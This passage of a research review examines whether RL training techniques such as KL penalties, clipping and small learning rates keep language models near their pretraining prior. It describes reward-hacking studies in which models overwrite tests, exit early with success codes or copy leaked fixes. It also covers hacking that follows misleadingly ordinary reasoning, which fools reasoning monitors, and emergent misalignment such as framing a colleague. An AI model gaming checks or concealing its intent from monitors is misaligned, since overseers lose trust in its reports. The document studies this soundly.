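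Clipping isn't a strict limit even within one batch. According to *EPIC* (2026), it changes the incentive once a sampled token crosses the boundary, but it does not constrain every probability. All tokens share the same network, so an update meant for one can still change the probabilities of others.

A newer method loosens the limit on raising the probability of rare tokens, which is where the safety argument most needs a limit. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that clipping blocks a rise in a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, which moves very little probability, but may allow a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves a lot. Their method, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), instead limits how much probability moves. Tmax uses DPPO with a threshold of 0.1, so a token's probability could rise from 0.00001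 to nearly 0.1 before the limit applied.

A quantilizer would allow this ratio of about 10,000 only if its q were one in 10,000 or lower. Qi and colleagues want to let rare tokens become more probable because these tokens help a model discover new solutions. The learning rate is probably too low for such a jump in one batch, but the rule no longer prevents it.

#### Small learning rates and early stopping

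Tmax trains for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. Its optimizer changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so no weight should move by much more than 0.0005 in total. That is small compared with typical weights, which are a few hundredths. The 9-billion-parameter model's score still rose from 49 to 66 percent, so a small change in the weights can alter behavior considerably.

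The limit that a small learning rate puts on weight changes also disappears in long runs. NVIDIA's team used a learning rate of 0.000002 and describes stable training for hundreds of thousands of steps. At that rate, a weight could in principle move by 0.4 over 200,000 steps, far more than its original size.

Early stopping limits the number of steps. The Tmax team tested its model every 100 steps and kept the version with the best benchmark score. This helps protect against collapse, since many of the team's runs broke down after 300 steps. But it responds only to falling scores, so it would not stop a run in which the model raised its score by exploiting weak tests.

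#### Low-rank updates

Some developers save memory by training only a low-rank update, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to each large weight matrix. This restricts the kinds of change that training can make but not their size, so it doesn't cap the KL or any probability ratio. The method may still reduce drift in practice, but a developer would have to measure that for each run.

#### Learning only from the model's own attempts

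Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Tmax's standard run produces about 128,000 attempts (500 steps, each with 8 tasks and 32 attempts per task). If an exploit's probability stayed at one in a million per attempt, it would have about a 12 percent chance of appearing at least once during the run.

Some evidence suggests that this keeps policies from drifting far. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0, in which the KL from the reference rose at first and then fluctuated instead of climbing steadily. Lambert also cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the original model, and that the divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much models forgot earlier skills.

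But Shenfeld's team measured KL(reference‖policy), which stays small even when a policy often does something the reference model almost never did. If a policy started giving a one-in-a-million answer half the time and otherwise behaved like the reference model, KL(reference‖policy) would be only 0.69 nats, while KL(policy‖reference) would be 6.2 nats. A model can therefore retain nearly all its earlier knowledge and still have learned a dangerous behavior.

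#### Pass/fail rewards

A reward of 0 or 1 limits drift only if some KL penalty remains. Even with a tiny penalty weight β, the best policy's probability ratios stay within the earlier cap of 1/s, where s is the reference model's pass rate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective no longer depends on the base model. Every policy that always passes then scores equally well, including one that uses the same trick on every test.

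*Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL into two parts. One comes from moving probability from wrong answers to right ones, and the other from shifting probability among the right answers and among the wrong ones. If the reference passes half the time, a policy that always passes needs only 0.69 nats for the first part. With β = 0, the reward does nothing to limit the second part.

Pass/fail training can also reinforce rare successes most strongly. GLM-5 makes 32 attempts at each problem, and GRPO rescales their rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each passing attempt scores 1 if 16 pass, but a lone passing attempt scores about 5.6. Lone successes should be common, because the GLM-5 team chooses math and science problems that its previous model solved rarely or never. The team keeps only problems that stronger models can solve, so an honest solution is possible. But if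 the one passing attempt exploited a flaw in the checker, training reinforces that exploit more than five times as strongly as a correct answer to a problem that half the attempts pass.

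## Do heavily trained models still act as the pretrained model might?

Heavily trained models mostly do things that their pretrained versions could also have done, but they do some of them far more often. Some researchers expect the pretraining prior to survive even without a KL penalty, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces. Studies of problem-solving and forgetting partly support this. But models have learned to cheat most of the time on coding tasks with flawed tests.

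### Training reinforces only what the model tries

Reinforcement learning gives no score to a text that the model never writes, so no update pushes the model directly towards that text.

How much protection this gives depends on the number of attempts. In the Tmax example, a run of about 128,000 attempts would probably miss an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, but would almost certainly find one with a one-in-10,000 chance. An exploit also needs to turn up on only one problem, because the same network answers them all and a trick that earns a reward on one can become more likely on others.

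An experiment at the UK AI Security Institute shows how much exploration matters. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models to try to reproduce a November 2025 result from Anthropic. Their programming tasks had three flaws. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or change the test report to show "passed".

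The team fine-tuned four models on about 70,000 invented documents describing these hacks. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned models used the hacks very rarely, while the original models never did. The team then trained the fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning, using no KL penalty and not mentioning the hacks in the prompt. Both Olmo models reliably learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Even for the Olmo models, the team had to encourage exploration by sampling more attempts per problem and letting each update raise a token's probability further.

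The team also accidentally trained the fine-tuned models with a prompt that described the hacks, and all four then learned to use them. So the GPT-OSS models probably failed to learn the hacks earlier because they almost never tried them.

Limited exploration can also keep a model from finding safe behavior. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned small grid puzzles into text. Each puzzle has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In a boat race, for example, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles but is supposed to complete laps. Without any extra training, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow until the episode ended.

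Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The researchers think the models were competent enough at the start to settle on a strategy that earned points before they had tried a safe one. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a bonus for varied behavior fixed this.

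### Can the base model do the same with more tries?

If reinforcement learning only strengthens existing behavior, a base model should match its trained version when given more attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

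Suppose the base model solves one problem 2 percent of the time and another 0.5 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 60 percent of the time and never solves the second.

| Average share of the two problems solved | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 try | 1.3% | 30% |
| Within 128 tries | 70% | 50% |
| Within 1,024 tries | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful for getting a single answer, but the base model can solve more problems if someone checks a thousand answers to each.

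*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) applied this test to math, coding and other tasks with checkable answers. A model can reach the right number in a math problem by luck, so the researchers also checked solutions by hand. Lucky passes are less likely in coding because unit tests check the code. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), base models caught up with their trained versions at large k, when they had many attempts at each problem. That paper also cites work showing that base models already backtrack and check their own steps, and that training makes a model's answers less varied.

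In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning did improve pass@128 beyond the base model, but only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. The paper argues that this explains why studies disagree. Pretraining covers standard math and coding so well that the base model already solves most problems within 128 tries, while the studies that found gains used artificial tasks that pretraining had barely covered.

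*What RL Brings to Reasoning* takes a middle position in its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". It compares several explanations by intervening on one trained model's base version while the base model works on hard competition problems.

These results give the safety argument less support than they seem to. If a base model has an even chance of solving a problem within 128 tries, it succeeds on about 0.54 percent of tries. Training it to succeed every time makes success 185 times likelier. The base model could already solve the problem, but a quantilizer would need a q below 0.6 percent to raise the success rate that much. If training raised the probability of a harmful act by the same factor, a rare accident would become routine.

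Unfamiliar work with tools is closer to the artificial tasks than to school math, so training may teach an agent to do things its base model would almost never do, even in many tries.

### Why online training forgets so little

Reinforcement learning also damages a model's other skills less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) notes that this is surprising. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to cover every kind of answer in its examples, while reinforcement learning lets it concentrate on one kind that scores well, so one might expect reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting.

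The paper looks for an explanation in a simplified model made of bell curves. In this model, supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the starting policy has a single peak. But when the policy has several peaks, which is more like a language model, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, apparently because it can move probability onto an existing peak.

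*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025), which linked forgetting to KL divergence, also tested whether the training algorithm itself affects forgetting. In one experiment, a network learned a task about odd and even handwritten digits. Plotted against KL from the starting network, forgetting followed the same curve for reinforcement learning and supervised runs. The researchers then built a set of supervised examples designed to minimize forgetting, and training on it balanced new and old skills as well as reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore depends more on the network's final behavior than on the training method.

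Lambert explains the result as a bias towards solutions close to the original model. The result is the best evidence that something like the prior persists without a penalty, but it supports the safety argument only when the closest high-scoring behavior is also good. Suppose the base model solves a problem honestly once in a billion attempts and cheats successfully once in a thousand. Always solving it honestly requires a KL of 20.7 nats, while always cheating requires 6.9, so a bias towards nearby solutions favors cheating.

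### How often trained models cheat on coding tasks

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave models an easy way to cheat and measured how often they used it. The models solved medium and hard programming problems from the LeetCode website. A program earned half a point if it compiled and three more if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that runs the tests, though the researchers never suggested doing so. Production systems would not normally allow this, and the researchers describe it as a stress test.

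The experiment started with two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2, because they came out before training on checkable rewards became standard. Any hacking they learned should therefore come from the experiment. Training followed the same pattern for both, with five random seeds each.

1. For about the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the tests, but the new tests were still real ones that the model's own program failed.
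2. The models then mostly went back to solving the problems, with little success.
3. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with statements that simply print a message, and this soon dominated.

The table shows what the models did afterwards on new LeetCode problems. The researchers measured hacking when the models could change the test function, and honest success when it was locked. They did not report the locked-training comparison for the two Qwen3 models, which they trained to check a newer family.

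| Model | Hacking after training with open tests | Hacking after training with locked tests | Honest success after training with open tests | Honest success after training with locked tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 78.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 79.0% | – | 11.5% | – |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 75.2% | – | 14.0% | – |

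The models seem to have turned to hacking because honest rewards were scarce. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and never returned to hacking, but Llama did return to it. The more tightly the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, the sooner hacking took over.

Phi-4-mini almost stopped solving problems honestly during training, which shows how far it moved from the reference model. A hack and a correct program earned the same reward, so the KL-penalized optimum would multiply the probability of both by the same factor on any given problem. Honest solutions should therefore have stayed more common than successful hacks wherever the starting model produced them more often. Unless successful hacks were already more common on nearly every problem, the network must have learned to hack on problems where that was the only way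 to earn the reward, then done the same on the others.

With the tests locked, Phi-4-mini still solved 57.3 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark. The version trained with locked tests solved 68.2 percent. This supports the earlier point that a model can keep most of its skills and still learn a dangerous behavior.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied when hacking arose across 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters. One group of tasks had a similar flaw in the tests, and in the other, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the problem. The researchers recorded the step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks.

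A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably make that step happen sooner. In the second group, incorrect programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first. Programs that just listed the expected outputs were much rarer, but they ended up dominating. Sampling more attempts per problem could make hacking start sooner, as the exploration argument predicts. Putting easy problems first also made it start sooner, possibly because honest successes became scarce later in the run.

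Problem orders that the researchers selected with a simulator delayed hacking by 96.6 percent on average, compared with four ordinary orders. A lower learning rate probably also delayed it. In the runs that used less than half the usual rate, the simulator's error was exactly zero, which suggests that none of them reached the halfway mark before training ended.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) also treats hacking as a matter of training dynamics, not only of badly written rewards. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) argue that before a model trained on a proxy reward starts to cheat, it learns to judge whether an answer is correct and whether the scorer will accept it. If so, a low hacking rate early in a run is weak evidence that the run is safe.

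### Runs with and without a KL penalty

Wu and Tang used a KL penalty with β = 0.001 throughout, and *SimHack* used the same weight by default. Their results show that a penalty this light does not prevent hacking. Neither paper reports how the results change with the penalty's strength, so they don't establish that the weak penalty caused the hacking.

Golechha and colleagues made that comparison. In one set of runs, the prompt described the three hacks and asked the model not to use them. They trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, setting the KL penalty's weight, β, to 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and also tried 0.1 with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. All the models learned to hack at most settings, generally faster with a lighter penalty.

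The size of the rewards explains why the penalty made so little difference. Passing the tests earned 4 points. At β = 0.1, always using a hack that the reference policy uses once in a million attempts would subtract only about 1.4. The hacks were probably far more common than that in the reference policy, because the prompt described them, which would make the penalty even smaller. (The algorithm rescales rewards, so these figures are only approximate.)

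*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. A heavier penalty would slow both hacking and real improvement, since they earn the same reward.

Some researchers have therefore tried to restrict the direction of weight updates instead. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on math problems that contained a loophole. They first trained it briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions its weights moved in. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that followed those directions.

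| Method, all with β = 0.001 | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Updates limited to five clean directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Ordinary training reached a proxy reward near 0.9 within about 50 steps. Gradient regularization, which Ackermann and colleagues had found more effective than a KL penalty, only delayed the collapse in this study. The researchers call the study preliminary, and it covers one small model and one loophole.

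Using a similar idea, Wu and Tang found a pattern in the network's internal activity that distinguishes sentences about taking shortcuts from sentences about doing a job properly, and reduced the reward for attempts that showed it strongly. This lowered hacking in the two Qwen3 models from 79.0 to 18.1 percent and from 75.2 to 16.0 percent, and raised honest success.

A reference model can also be used in the reward to discourage hacking. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trains models to follow instructions that a program can check, and calibrates the reward with the reference model's probabilities. Without the KL penalty, the trained model still followed more instructions than before training, and its answers kept most of their quality. So removing the penalty need not lead to hacking if another part of training discourages it.

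### Ordinary reasoning before a hack

In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, models trained without the KL penalty often discussed the hack in their written reasoning before using it. Models trained with the penalty (β = 0.02) were more likely to reason as if they were solving the problem and then hack anyway. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model hacked at similar rates with and without the penalty, but the penalized run had far more of this misleading reasoning, even though the prompt told both runs to make their reasoning match their answers.

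The team treated this as a tentative finding from a few runs. They later saw the same effect consistently with more random seeds and with a second family of models.

One possible reason follows from the formula for the penalized optimum. Suppose the reference policy openly plans a hack in one answer out of 10,000 and carries out half of those plans. In the rest of its answers the reasoning looks ordinary, but one in 1,000 still ends in a hack. Silent hacks are then 20 times as common as open ones. Both kinds earn the same reward, so the penalty preserves that ratio, and about 95 percent of the trained policy's hacks are silent. Without the penalty, the ratio can change, and open planning can become more common if it makes hacks more reliable.

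The explanation is incomplete, because removing the penalty from the reasoning text alone did not always make the reasoning honest. One reader of the post deleted a released model's reasoning, and the model hacked in all 20 samples, so its reasoning may have had little influence on its choice to hack.

This is awkward for the safety argument, because the penalty kept the reasoning close to what a model imitating people would write while the final action changed completely. People who monitor an agent by reading its reasoning would see less cause for alarm in the penalized model than in the unpenalized one.

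When only the final answer earns a reward, a heavily trained model's reasoning text can also drift away from ordinary language. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that looks only at the answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from invented reasoning. It can't distinguish readable reasoning from gibberish either.

Golechha and colleagues found some garbled reasoning in their trained models. An automated judge had misclassified it as strategic planning, so they switched to a stricter judge that treats confused text as harmless. That was probably right for their models, but a monitor with the same rule would miss a plan written in a form that people can't read. Their comparison gives little evidence on whether a heavier KL penalty would prevent models from drifting into unreadable text. In principle it should, because such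 text is very improbable under the reference policy and makes up a large share of the tokens that the penalty covers.

### Would people do the same?

Most of the known coding hacks are things that programmers also do. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists editing or deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success code. It also describes how a model can find the answer in a project's history. Developers often build training tasks by rewinding a public project to just before someone fixed a bug, and if they do this carelessly, the fix stays in the history.

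Agents find leftover solutions. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that an agent working on Django, a web framework, used an ordinary version-control command to display the real fix, then changed the code and checked the result. Other agents copied finished code from a build folder or a parallel source directory. The team then deleted the leaked material and protected the test files.

A human programmer asked to fix a bug might well look for an existing fix first, so a model that does the same is acting consistently with a pretraining prior that survived training. The fault lies mainly with the people who left the answer in the project. A KL penalty would do little to prevent this behavior, because the reference policy would probably look for an existing fix fairly often too.

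Hacking can also depend on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to reach a target number by arithmetic, but they could also change the program that checked their answer. When the training prompt pointed out this loophole, two Qwen models used it nearly 100 percent of the time. Without that line at test time, hacking almost disappeared. Training had changed how the models responded to prompts that mentioned the loophole and left their other behavior much as it was, although without the mention they may also just have failed to notice the loophole.

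But a quantilizer is supposed to limit how often an agent does something, and many programmers who sometimes weaken a test do so on fewer than three quarters of their tasks. As a rough comparison, Phi-4-mini hacked 2.5 percent of the time after training with locked tests, which gave it no opportunity to hack, and 99.9 percent of the time after training with the opportunity. A 0.1-quantilizer built on the model trained with locked tests could hack at most ten times as often as that model, or 25 percent of the time.

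Many of these hacks were not extremely rare to begin with. Phi-4-mini was already trying to rewrite tests in its first steps, and the version that worked became dominant after about 6,400 attempts. The experiments therefore show that training can amplify moderately unusual behavior, but not that it would find an act the pretrained model would commit once in a billion tasks.

A pretraining prior that survives reinforcement learning can also spread misbehavior from one task to others. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) found that models that learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues suggest that such a model generalizes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If they are right, the model is using an association it probably learned from human text,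 where characters who cheat tend to lie as well. Reinforcement learning would then need to reinforce only the cheating, and the other misbehavior would follow from what the model learned in pretraining.

Their attempt to reproduce the result had mixed success. After being fine-tuned on the invented documents and trained with reinforcement learning, the two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65 and 39 percent of trials of one test. But a comparison model trained with the hacks disabled also became somewhat worse, and the largest GPT-OSS model's overall misalignment score fell in one setting. The KL penalty may have reduced the problem. With one style of prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's misalignment score was 8.6 percent with no penalty and 4.4 percent at β = 0.1. These were among the highest scores in the sweep, and the team warns that misleading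 reasoning may make misalignment harder to detect in the penalized runs.

Developers can't count on removing every opportunity to cheat. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva argue that closing loopholes in advance becomes harder as training tasks grow more complex and more like real-world settings. They give the example of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without knowing the penalty weight and reference policy used to train those agents, outsiders can't tell whether a stricter KL penalty would have stopped them.
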